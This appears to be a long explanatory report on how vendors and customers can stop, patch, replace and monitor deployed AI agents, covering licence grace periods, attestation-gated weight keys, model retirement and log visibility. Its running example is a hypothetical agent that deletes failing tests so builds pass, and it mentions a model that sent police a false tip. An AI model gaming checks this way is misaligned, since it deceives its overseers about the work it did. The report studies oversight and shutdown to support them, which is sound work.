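Many vendors add a grace period so that the product keeps working after its licence or connection lapses, and a late invoice or a broken cable doesn't interrupt the customer's business. An older Citrix network appliance allows 30 days after its licence expires. It also allows 30 days when it loses contact with its management centre, starting after two missed heartbeats.

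### Remaining term plus grace period

If a vendor can stop a product only by refusing to renew its licence, the product will stop no later than the time left on the licence plus the grace period, counted from the day the vendor decides. This assumes that the product stops when the grace period ends and that the customer can't extend either period.

Cisco Meraki makes Wi-Fi access points, switches and other network equipment that customers manage through Cisco's cloud. Under its co-termination licences, all the devices in an organisation share one expiry date. Cisco Meraki's *Co-Termination Licensing FAQs* lists terms of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 years, followed by a 30-day grace period. If the bank started a one-year licence today and Cisco immediately decided not to renew it, the equipment could run for another 395 days (365 + 30). With a ten-year licence, it could run for about 3,680 days.

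Customers can delay the date a little. Cisco Meraki's *Co-Term License Problem* describes a button that resets the grace period once. If the reset gives a full second month, the one-year case would last 425 days. Buying more licences can also move the shared date. In Cisco's example, a customer with ten access points on one-year licences buys six more one-year licences after four months. Cisco averages the time across all sixteen devices, which makes the shared date six weeks later. To let a customer's licence run out, a vendor would therefore have to refuse new sales as well as renewals.

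Suppose a vendor sold the build-repair agent on the same terms, with a one-year licence and no other switch. At the 15 actions a minute assumed earlier, an agent that nobody else stopped could take about 8.5 million more actions before the product shut down. Nobody would rely on an expiry date in an emergency, but it is more useful for stopping forgotten copies, such as an agent still running on a server whose owner left the company two years ago.

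### What four products do when the licence or connection lapses

The formula gives only a date, and what happens on that date depends on the licensing model. Cisco Meraki has two models with the same 30-day grace period but different results. When a co-termination licence lapses, the devices stop passing client traffic, so the office loses its network. They still pass management traffic, so they can detect when the customer has renewed. When a subscription lapses, the devices keep their last valid configuration, according to Cisco Meraki's *Meraki Subscription License Out of Compliance*. Administrators can no longer change settings, see monitoring data, start updates or get support. A vendor that refused to renew a subscription like this would not stop the product, but the customer could no longer adjust it.

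A vendor's own staff can be unsure what happens when a licence lapses. In the forum thread *Licensing Info*, a customer asked whether a network would keep running after a co-termination shutdown. Ryan Miles, a Meraki employee, guessed that switches "maybe still pass traffic" but said he hadn't tested one in a long time.

Azure Local is Microsoft's software for running virtual machines and some of its cloud services on hardware in the customer's building. The *Azure Local FAQ* says hyperconverged clusters must synchronise with Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If a cluster doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer can't create new ones. A build-repair agent would therefore carry on in a long-lived virtual machine but would stop if it needed a new one for every session.

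Being offline can disrupt containers on Azure Local much more than virtual machines. Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises them across a group of machines. The certificates in Microsoft's version for Azure Local last 30 days, and a cluster that stays offline longer than that may stop working until the customer deletes and rebuilds it. So whether 30 days offline stops the agent could depend on whether the bank had put it in a container or directly in a virtual machine.

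Microsoft also offers a version of Azure Local for sites that stay disconnected, which runs the control plane in the customer's building. This version sends registration data to Microsoft only at deployment and when the customer renews the licence.

AWS Outposts are racks of Amazon's servers that AWS installs and manages on a customer's premises. If an Outpost loses its connection to the AWS data centres that control it, its machines keep running, but AWS warns that customers can't launch, start, stop or terminate machines until the connection returns. The bank's engineer would lose the usual way to stop the agent when it was hardest to supervise from outside.

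The engineer could still log in over the local network and kill the agent, but to reach a local Kubernetes cluster they would need a certificate downloaded beforehand, because AWS says its identity service is unavailable during a disconnection. Cutting the power would also stop the agent, but it might start running again when the power came back. AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store* (2024) announced that machines that start from the server's own disks could now recover from a power failure without a connection. The change did not cover machines that start from Amazon's separate block storage service.

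AWS can stop machines on an Outpost while the connection is up. AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance* explains that if hardware is failing and the customer hasn't moved an affected machine by a set date, AWS stops and restarts it. If the bank unplugs the connection, AWS can no longer stop the machines, and they keep running. They also don't stop automatically when the contract ends, because AWS renews the rental month by month if the customer gives no instructions.

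Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped needs no connection to Google, which says the product is built to remain disconnected "in perpetuity". Customers download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive. Under its June 2024 terms, since replaced, Google (2024) required customers whose subscriptions had ended to stop using the software and delete every copy, including the models. Google could also suspend a customer's use of its models immediately for certain breaches, but the terms described no technical means of doing so. Because of the air gap, Google would have to rely on someone with access to the system to carry out the suspension.

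| Product | What lapses | What stops | What keeps running | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Meraki, co-termination licence | Licence | Client traffic and most management functions | Management traffic | 30 days after expiry, with one possible extension |
| Cisco Meraki, subscription | Licence | Configuration, monitoring, customer-started updates and support | The devices, with their last valid settings | 30 days after expiry |
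| Azure Local, virtual machines | Connection | Creation of new virtual machines | Existing virtual machines | After 30 days |
| Azure Local, Kubernetes | Connection | Possibly the whole cluster | Possibly nothing on the cluster | After 30 days |
| AWS Outposts | Connection | Launching, starting, stopping and terminating machines through AWS | Machines already running | At once, until the connection returns |
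| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped (2024 terms) | Subscription | Whatever the customer shuts down and deletes | Everything else | When the customer acts |

### Encrypted weights and the key that opens them

A vendor that installs its model on a customer's premises must guard against theft of the weights as well as non-payment. It can deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that can prove what software it is running. This also lets the vendor switch the model off by withholding the key.

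The chip maker NVIDIA has published a design for this. It uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects so that even the administrators of the host computer can't read it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and its companion pages describe roughly these steps:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and builds and signs the software image that will run them. It also writes a policy that specifies which hardware and software may receive the key, and puts the key and the policy in a key service on the customer's premises.
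2. The infrastructure operator starts a confidential virtual machine from the vendor's image.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software. The virtual machine sends these to a verifier as evidence. This is attestation.
4. If the evidence matches the policy, the key service releases the key.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

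According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the measurements cover the operating system's kernel, the drivers and the program that runs the model, among other things. If an administrator altered any of these to get at the weights, the measurements would change and the machine would not receive the key. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that already use the underlying technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

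The vendor switches the model off by disabling the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test for this. The expected result is that decryption fails "during boot or startup" and the service doesn't run. The operator can't get around a disabled key with an emergency restart. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to relaunch or replace the virtual machine to restore service, but this doesn't give anyone the key. If the repair changes a measured component, the key service withholds the key until someone approves the new measurement.

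But a model that has already started doesn't need the key again, because the decrypted weights are in memory. It can keep answering until the machine restarts. If the vendor disables the key and the bank restarts its servers once a month, the build-repair agent could go on using the model for weeks. The model would then fail to load at the next restart, possibly after everyone had forgotten the incident.

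The infrastructure operator can end this delay. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can still power off the machine, block its network or refuse to start it. If the vendor and the operator agree, the vendor disables the key, the operator restarts the machine, and the model stays off. If they disagree, the operator can stop the model immediately but can't start it again without the key. The vendor can disable the key, but this doesn't stop the model until the next restart.

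If the key service is in the customer's building, the vendor also has to get its instruction to disable the key to that building. On an air-gapped site, somebody would have to carry the instruction in. Even without an instruction, an isolated machine could lose the ability to restart, because attestation relies on data that expires, such as certificates and lists of revoked hardware. In NVIDIA's tests, a machine with expired data fails attestation and gets no key. If nobody brings in fresh data, a model that has run without trouble for months may not restart after a power cut.

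To stop the agent sooner, a vendor can program the virtual machine to prove itself repeatedly and shut down if it can't. The vendor then doesn't have to wait for somebody to restart the server.

### What Google, Amazon and Anthropic have published

Google's Gemini on GDC connected API runs a Gemini model on a single server in the customer's building. *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes the server as the customer's own hardware, though it must match a configuration that Google certifies. The customer orders the server, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which maintain an attestation heartbeat with Google over the internet. According to Google, if the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the heartbeat resumes.

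Unlike an Outpost, this product must keep renewing its permission to run through its connection to Google. If the bank unplugs the cable, the model stops about half an hour later. Google presents attestation as protection for the weights and the customer's prompts, and does not describe deliberately refusing a heartbeat. But if Google's service stopped accepting the heartbeat of one customer's server, the same rule should shut that server down. In that half hour, at 15 actions a minute, the build-repair agent could take about 450 more actions. Any script already running in the bank's sandbox would continue after the model stopped, since only the model is on the Gemini server.

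Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells Gemini on this kind of hardware, also offers it for fully air-gapped sites, where the hardware cannot send a heartbeat to Google. Google does not appear to have published what happens at those sites when a subscription ends, or whether the model can restart indefinitely without new approval.

Less is public about Claude in AWS AI Factories. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements but doesn't list them. Neither company appears to have published who holds the keys to the weights, whether the machines must renew an attestation, or how long Claude would keep working without a connection. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, looked for answers the day after the launch and found no statement on who owns the weights and no description of running the system without a network. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic's announcement describes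 the AI Factory as connected to the AWS services the customer already uses.

A bank considering an AI Factory can't tell from public documents whether Claude would keep running through a week offline, or start again if it were restarted during that week. Outposts keep running when disconnected, but AI Factories are a different product and may behave differently. The bank should ask for separate written answers about a model that is already loaded and one that has to restart.

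AWS can probably stop Claude, because it operates the machines Claude runs on. Zero operator access prevents AWS staff from reading prompts and answers, but they don't need to read them to stop the service. It is less clear whether Anthropic could stop Claude on those machines without AWS's help.

### Why plain weights have no switch

Unencrypted weights are a file of numbers. A separate program loads the file and computes the output, so any licence check has to be in that program. A customer can avoid the check by loading the same file into another program, and for most open-weight models several free ones are available.

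A commercial licence for plain weights can have an expiry date, and the customer might well respect it, but nothing in the file enforces it. Encryption protects a model only until someone steals the decrypted weights, because disabling the key has no effect on the stolen copy.

### The danger of a vendor's switch

A switch that lets a vendor stop a dangerous agent also lets it stop a useful one, by mistake or because somebody has forced it to. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended the company's Microsoft services, including Outlook email and Teams. Nayara objected that it had paid for its licences in full, and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut it off. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi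 High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

Microsoft hosted the services, so it was technically able to suspend them without waiting for a licence to run out, whether or not its contract allowed this. If Nayara had been using a vendor's agents to schedule shipments or order spare parts, a similar suspension could have interrupted physical work.

Apart from the risk of coercion, a licence server that fails or wrongly marks a customer as unpaid can stop a working product. Under Google's 30-minute limit, a cut cable outside the bank could take the bank's model offline. An attacker with a key-release administrator's access could also disable the model for every customer whose keys the service holds, and perhaps demand a ransom. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not protect against.

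One way to protect a customer from its vendor is a grace period before a shutdown takes effect. Nayara got its services back about eight days after losing them, so a 30-day grace period would have covered the whole dispute and given its lawyers time to reach a judge before anything stopped. But a delay that long would make the switch nearly useless in an emergency, because a misbehaving agent would also get 30 days, enough for 648,000 actions at 15 a minute.

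Vendors can reduce the damage in other ways. They can narrow the switch so that it stops one agent or model without affecting the customer's email and files. They can require two people to approve its use, which makes theft and error less likely but does little against a government order addressed to the company. Or they can limit the switch to preventing restarts, so that a model already loaded keeps running after its key is disabled. This gives the customer some time to find a replacement, although a power cut could end that time without warning.

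In ordinary incidents, vendors rarely need a switch because customers have better ones. The bank's engineer can kill a container in seconds without having to persuade anyone at another company that the agent is misbehaving. A vendor's switch is most valuable when whoever is running the agent doesn't want to stop it. This could be a thief running a stolen copy, a customer using the agent to attack someone else, or a customer ignoring the vendor's warning about a serious fault that the vendor found first. Customers fear the switch because it can work against their wishes too.

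Cornelißen concludes that an organisation has to use open models if it needs to keep working after a vendor is no longer willing or allowed to serve it. With an open model, however, no vendor can stop the agent if the organisation's own staff can't. A bank might reasonably accept a 30-minute lease on an agent that edits code unsupervised, since its engineers can repair builds by hand for a few days, but insist on at least 30 days' grace for its email.

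## Who can patch or replace the agent

The bank's engineer has shut down the build-repair agent by killing its container and revoking its token. The bank still wants its builds repaired, but before anyone restarts the agent, somebody has to change it so that it doesn't delete failing tests again. The fault could be in the model, the software around it or the bank's own instructions, and different firms control these.

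Whoever can update a product can usually stop it too. If a vendor can install software on the bank's machines without asking, it can install a version that does nothing. If the bank has to install updates itself, the vendor can only publish a fix and urge the bank to install it.

### Push and pull updates

In a push update, the vendor decides when the customer's machines receive the new version, and the machines install it automatically. In a pull update, the vendor publishes the new version and the customer decides when to download, test and install it. Many pushed products open the connection themselves to check for updates from the vendor, as Anthropic's worker does to get its tasks. They still count as push because nobody at the customer has to approve the updates.

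Careful customers install a pulled update on a test machine, then on a few unimportant ones, and then on the rest. A vendor can do the same with a pushed update through a staged rollout, sending it to a small group of machines, watching for crashes, and moving on to a larger group if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage if the update is faulty, but the machines updated last wait longer for the fix.

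### CrowdStrike's faulty push

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent its Windows sensors a small file of new detection rules. The company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had crashed computers around the world. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) gives Microsoft's count of 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

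CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, when the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, as did the tests, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules sent on 19 July did check the last field, and the sensor tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

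Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't received it. Computers that already had it usually crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. The non-profit Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) describes an automated repair that followed within days. The repair worked if the sensor quarantined the file before loading it, which could take two or three restarts. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

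Customers could already choose to run a sensor one or two versions behind the latest, but those who did still got the file because CrowdStrike classed detection rules as configuration data and sent them out separately. The company has since begun sending the rules out in stages, and customers can now receive them early, receive them in the general rollout, or pause them. CIS warns that a sensor becomes less effective over time if its rule updates are paused.

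An agent's version controls could have the same gap. The bank might pin the harness to one version and still receive a new safety filter from the model provider. Before buying, the bank should ask the vendor which changes can affect the agent without a new version number.

### Exchange, SharePoint and slow patching

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft published emergency fixes for four flaws in Exchange Server, email software that many organisations run on their own machines. Attackers were already using the flaws to install web shells, small scripts that let them send commands to a server over the internet. Microsoft could publish the fixes but had to wait for customers to install them. Using data from the security firm RiskIQ, it counted nearly 400,000 Exchange servers at the start of March, and about 82,000 that still needed the update on 12 March.

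Installing the update did not remove a web shell that was already there. In April the FBI obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas to remove one group's web shells from privately owned servers in the United States. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. The US Justice Department announced on 13 April that the FBI had done this on hundreds of servers. The FBI did not ask the owners first, though it tried to notify them. It also did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malicious software, so an owner who did nothing still had a vulnerable server.

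Customers who ran their own servers for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, had a similar problem in July 2025, when attackers got around an earlier fix. Microsoft began releasing emergency updates on 20 July. The flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs. The attackers had also stolen cryptographic keys that could let them back into a patched server, so customers had to replace the keys as well. The bank would face the same problem if it patched its agent but left a leaked repository token valid.

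Patching has since become slower. Every year the telecoms company Verizon analyses data breaches and how organisations deal with known flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover about 13,000 organisations. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion patching records from four years of these reports.

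In the previous year's report, organisations did better at fixing flaws in equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access appliances. They still fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws, despite working hard at it, according to SecurityWeek.

These figures describe ordinary software, and agents may differ. But if the bank runs an agent server itself, the update will probably compete with other work for the same staff's time. An agent left running for 43 days at 15 actions a minute would take 928,800 actions before the fix arrived. The bank should keep a dangerous agent off until the fix is in place, although builds will go unrepaired in the meantime.

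### What can need fixing

The same deleted tests could come from a fault in several parts of the agent:

- The weights. Training may have taught the model to make tests pass by any means available.
- The harness. It might shorten long error messages, so that the model never sees why a test failed.
- The worker. This part is unlikely to cause the deletions, but a fault in it could keep them going after a stop command.
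- The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. The bank may have written "get the build passing" and said nothing about keeping the tests.
- The safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests to the model and its answers. It may fail to recognise harmful behaviour, or block useful work.
- The tool connectors, which link the agent to other systems. The connector to the code repository may allow the agent to delete files when it only needs to edit them.

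The harness can need frequent changes even if nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic explains that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and these go out of date as models improve. Claude Code went from version 2.1.220 to 2.1.224 in one week, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default permission mode, so software approves most of the agent's actions in place of a person. A customer that installed every update without reading the notes could have ended up with an agent that asked for permission less often.

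### Who can change each part

If the vendor hosts everything, it can repair the harness for all its customers at once. Anthropic's design lets a new harness resume a session from the log after a crash, so the company could probably replace a faulty harness in the middle of a task. The customer doesn't have to do anything and may not know about the change.

The customer still controls the instructions it gives the agent. In Claude Managed Agents, the customer can update an agent's definition through the API, and Anthropic gives each definition a version. Within minutes, the bank could add a rule against deleting tests. It should then end any open sessions, because a session started under the old version may not pick up the new rule.

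#### Workers and self-hosted servers

When the customer runs the sandbox and the vendor runs the harness, the customer also has to maintain the worker. Anthropic publishes its worker as a program that customers download and install, and one installation method specifies an exact version. Anthropic could fix the harness overnight but still wait months for some customers to replace a faulty worker.

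The Python worker from May 2026 treats a graceful stop much like a forced one, and it will keep doing so on each machine until someone replaces it there. The customer also has to patch the sandbox image, the package of programs and libraries that each sandbox starts from.

In self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, the customer must also update the harness. Anthropic supplies the server as packages for standard container systems, and Cornelißen reports that customers need a separate installation for each client or trust level they want to keep apart. A bank that separated its payment systems from its test systems would therefore have at least two servers to patch.

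Other vendors of customer-run agent software work in a similar way. Lens, which makes a platform for running agents, gives customers a single command for upgrading the server. Sandboxes keep running during the upgrade and reconnect when the new server is ready. This is convenient for routine maintenance, but in an emergency the bank would have to stop the sandboxes separately, because a script could keep deleting tests during the upgrade.

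Coder sells a coding agent that runs entirely on the customer's infrastructure, including on air-gapped networks. The customer manages the agent's models, system prompts and connectors from one place. Retool, which sells software for building internal business applications, stops updating a stable release after six months but lets customers keep using it. Retool also plans to remove its connector for BigID, a data-management product, in early 2027. It won't convert the connection for customers, so those who still need it will have to rebuild it another way.

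Anthropic may have tried to make up for its lack of access by giving self-hosting customers eight hours to act on a flagged safety risk. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) relays this deadline from a headline in The New Stack, a technology news site. Owen had not seen the terms, and it is unclear from the headline whether "act" means installing an update or shutting the agents down. If the deadline is as reported, it is about 129 times shorter than the median in Verizon's data. Few customers could test and install an update that quickly in the usual way, so most would need someone on call who was allowed to stop the agents.

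#### AI Factories, air gaps and open weights

Cornelißen writes that an AWS AI Factory gets new Claude models when they appear in ordinary AWS regions, and that the providers decide which models each country gets. The bank can choose among the models on offer but can't install one on its own. It should ask whether it can postpone an update that would change a model it already uses.

On an air-gapped network, such as a classified military network, an installed model stays unchanged until the vendor supplies an update and someone inside installs it. A fix that Anthropic or Google could apply to its own service in an afternoon might have to wait for a courier, a security review and the next maintenance window.

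A customer that holds the weights can replace the model, retrain it or keep using it unchanged. If a model turned out to have a serious fault, some customers might never hear about it, because anyone can download open weights without leaving contact details.

The table shows who can change each part.

| Arrangement | Model | Safety classifier | Harness | Worker and sandbox image | System prompt and connectors | Does the other side have to agree? |
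|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the vendor | Customer chooses from the vendor's list | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Customer | No, for changes to the vendor's parts |
| Customer's sandbox, vendor's harness | Customer chooses from the vendor's list | Vendor | Vendor | Customer, usually with the vendor's worker | Customer | Only for the worker, which the customer has to install |
| Customer's harness, provider's model | Customer chooses from the provider's list | Usually the provider | Customer installs the vendor's updates | Customer installs the vendor's updates and maintains the image | Customer | Yes for the harness and worker; no for the provider's own service |
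| Cloud company's machines in the customer's building | Customer chooses from what AWS and the model's maker offer | Probably AWS or the model's maker | Depends on the harness | Depends on the harness | Usually the customer | Depends on the contract |
| Air-gapped | Whoever runs the closed network | Same | Same | Same | Same | Yes, someone inside has to install the vendor's updates |
| Weights held by the customer | Customer | Customer, if it uses one | Customer | Customer | Customer | No, unless the licence restricts changes |

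### Why a fault in the weights has no small patch

A programmer can sometimes fix a bug in an ordinary program by changing a single line. CrowdStrike could fix its mismatch by supplying the missing value and checking the length of the list. A programmer can't correct a model's habit of deleting tests by editing a line, because the habit comes from the combined effect of a very large number of weights, which also affect how the model reads error messages, writes code and follows instructions.

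To change the habit in the model itself, the vendor has to train it further, for example on builds where the right answer is to repair the code and keep the test. That training can change other behaviour. The model might become reluctant to delete a test even when the bank asks it to, or learn to disable tests instead of deleting them. The vendor therefore has to repeat much of its testing before it can release the retrained model.

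Some vendors and customers use adapters, which are small files of adjustments applied on top of the model's original weights. An adapter is quick to download, but it can affect every task the model does, so it needs the same testing as new weights. A customer that buys the model through Anthropic or Amazon usually can't change the weights.

In the meantime, the bank could work around the fault by adding an instruction to the system prompt, though the model may not always follow it. It would be more reliable to have the code repository reject any change by the agent that removes a test, because this doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But it would block only the behaviour the bank had thought of, and the agent might instead rewrite a test so that it always passed.

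The bank could also switch to another model, which may be the quickest way to remove a fault in the weights, but the new model will have its own tendencies. Before switching, the bank should run the new model on copies of the builds that went wrong and check what happens to the tests.

### Pinned versions, retirement and fallback

Customers can prevent unexpected model changes by pinning the model, which means naming an exact version in the agent's settings. The provider then uses that version until the customer chooses another or the provider retires it. Without pinning, a setting such as "latest" can switch the agent to a new model without any action by the customer. Pinning keeps the customer's test results applicable to the model in use, but any known faults in that version also remain.

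A customer can't keep using the same hosted model forever. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It emails customers who use the model through its own interface, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply.

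Anthropic's published dates cover the platforms it operates. If the bank uses Claude through another company's platform, that company may set a different date. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells access to several firms' models, gives 14 days' notice under its *Model Support Policy*, though it may adjust this to match Anthropic's or OpenAI's schedule. Fourteen days is about a third of the median time organisations in Verizon's data took to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

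When a provider retires a model, inference stops for every agent that still calls it. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for automating tasks between business applications, that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Users had to choose a replacement, such as Sonnet 4.6 for Sonnet 4. Like an expired licence, a model's retirement can stop an abandoned agent, though a gateway that automatically tries another model after an error could keep the agent running.

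A provider can also withdraw one feature of a model but keep the model available. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would remove the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8 a month later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests for that mode would then return an error. An agent that depends on fast mode could fail even though its pinned model is still available.

Pinning a model doesn't always determine which one answers, because the default fallback in self-hosted Claude Managed Agents can pass a declined request to another Claude model. Vonk reports that Anthropic chooses the replacement and that the customer gets no notice of the switch, so the customer can find out only by reading the session afterwards. A weaker model than the one the bank approved could therefore make some of the changes to its repositories.

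Customers can turn this off by setting `inference.model_fallback` to false. The agent may then get stuck more often when the classifier declines harmless requests. The bank's agent can change forty repositories unsupervised, so the bank would probably do better to accept the interruptions and have a person review each refusal.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, will require manufacturers to provide security updates. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps those users can take.

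From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to use the product for less time. The updates must be free unless a business customer agrees to other terms for a custom-made product. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. In some cases, a manufacturer may support only the newest version if customers can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for changes to their systems.

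The law favours push updates where they suit the product, so security updates should install automatically by default in those cases, and users must have an easy way to opt out of or postpone them. The law's introductory text exempts settings where users wouldn't expect automatic updates, such as professional computer networks, so the bank could probably go on testing updates before installing them. The law doesn't make customers install anything, so it won't by itself shorten the 43 days.

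Anthropic's worker and its self-hosted server are programs that customers install, so they appear to fall under the law if Anthropic sells them in the EU. It is less clear whether the law covers a fully hosted agent. It covers remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, but generally not standalone online services.

The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that let an attacker take over the build-repair agent through hidden instructions could meet that definition. A flaw that led the agent to delete tests without any attacker probably wouldn't, even if it did the same damage. Manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Anthropic could issue a separate update for a fault in its worker, but if the fault were in the model's weights, the bank might have to accept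 a new model to get the fix.

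## Who can see what the agent is doing

Somebody has to notice that the build-repair agent is deleting tests before anyone can stop or repair it. Detection is the first part of the time to halt and can easily be the longest. In 2026 Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false murder tip, even though it was running the test and had the logs. A vendor whose agent runs on a customer's machines usually has fewer records, and sometimes none.

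### What each kind of record would show

An agent leaves five main kinds of record, and some of them would tell the bank very little about the deleted tests:

- Prompts and outputs are the text that goes to the model and the text that comes back. They would show what the bank asked for, and often why the model chose to delete a test.
- Tool calls and their results show each command and what it returned, including the deletion itself.
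- Network records show which servers the sandbox contacted and how much data it sent. They would show connections to the code host, but encryption would hide the changes.
- Usage counts show how many requests the agent made and how much text the model processed. Deleting a test takes less work than repairing the code, so the agent might look unusually efficient.
- Crash reports describe software failures. An agent that deletes tests without causing an error produces none.

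Even a full log of tool calls can omit changes the agent caused. If the agent starts a script that changes forty repositories, the log contains only the command that started the script and whatever the script printed. The code host's own history would show the changes to all forty, so the bank should compare it with the log.

### Who receives the records

When the vendor hosts everything, it has the fullest record. Anthropic stores a session's event history on its servers, and the customer can fetch all of it. The transcripts stay there until the customer deletes them, even when the customer supplies the sandbox. OpenAI also keeps the stored state of its Agents API until the customer deletes it. For these services, neither company offers zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request.

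If the bank runs the sandbox, Anthropic still receives the tool results that the worker sends back, but it can't check them against what happened on the bank's machines. Anthropic tells customers that it has "no visibility into what your worker does with session content once delivered". It also can't detect malicious software in the sandbox image. It can notice unusual use of the worker's key, but it can't tell whether the key has leaked.

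In self-hosted Claude Managed Agents, the customer's own server logs every tool call and its result. Pogorelec reports that the server can export this log over OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such records to monitoring software. The bank could set an alert for whenever the agent deletes a file from a test folder. It would also have to decide how long to keep sessions, because the server never deletes them based on age.

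The model provider still processes every prompt. When Anthropic is the provider, the three identifiers it receives contain no names or content, according to Vonk, though each encodes when the customer's server created it. A customer with a zero-retention agreement can extend it to its agents by hosting the harness itself, since Anthropic then handles only ordinary model requests. If the bank did this, it would gain a full record of what its agent did, and Anthropic would no longer have one to review.

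#### Telemetry from desktop applications

Telemetry is data a product sends about its own operation. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* covers Claude Desktop when a customer connects it to a model on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. By default, the application sends crash reports and usage statistics to Anthropic, but no prompts or answers. Customers can turn each category off. Anthropic warns that without crash reports it has "zero remote visibility into failures" and the customer has to collect and send the logs by hand.

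The application also checks for updates, and in coding sessions it checks with Anthropic about each web domain the agent fetches. Customers can turn these connections off too. If a customer turns everything off and uses an offline installer, the application needs to reach only the model provider.

Anthropic would not have learned about the deleted tests from any of this telemetry. The bank can learn more by exporting session activity to its own collector, a server that gathers logs. By default, the export contains event names, durations, errors and the amount of text processed. To see which files the agent deleted, the bank has to set the export to include tool details, the inputs to each tool.

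A small configuration mistake can leave part of this record empty. Suppose the bank sets the application to export over gRPC, one of the supported protocols. Sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, don't support gRPC, so they send ordinary web requests to the same address. If the collector there accepts only gRPC, it receives nothing from those sessions, and the security team may think nobody is using the agent.

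#### Zero operator access

In an AWS AI Factory, AWS can stop inference but can't read what the model is doing. Amazon promises zero operator access on its own Trainium chips and on NVIDIA's, and says model providers have no access to customer content. If the bank's agent were deleting tests, AWS staff would see a service running normally, so somebody at the bank would have to find the problem and call them.

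Google's connected Gemini server sends Google an attestation heartbeat, which Google can use to check that the machine is approved but not to see what the agent is doing. The machine could pass every check while the agent using it deleted every test in the bank.

On an air-gapped network, only people with access to that network can see the agent's records. When the customer holds the weights, there may be no record unless the customer's harness writes one. The table lists who usually receives each record. Where no vendor has documented a record, the entry is inferred from who runs the machine that produces it.

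| Arrangement | Prompts and outputs | Tool calls and results | Network traffic | Usage counts | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the vendor | Vendor; customer can fetch them | Vendor; customer can fetch them | Vendor; customer sees connections to its own systems | Vendor and customer | Vendor |
| Customer's sandbox, vendor's harness | Vendor; customer can fetch them | Vendor sees requests and returned results; customer can also watch the sandbox | Customer or sandbox provider | Vendor and customer | Each for the parts it runs |
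| Customer's harness, provider's model | Customer and model provider | Customer; provider sees results included in prompts | Customer | Customer and provider, with three identifiers if the provider is Anthropic | Customer |
| Cloud company's machines in the customer's building | Customer; AWS promises that neither its staff nor the model's maker has access | Depends on the harness | Customer, and AWS for its own equipment | Customer and probably AWS | AWS for its machines; the harness's maker if telemetry is on |
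| Air-gapped | Whoever runs the closed network | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Weights held by the customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, and the cloud company if it rents machines | Customer | Customer |

### How vendors catch misuse

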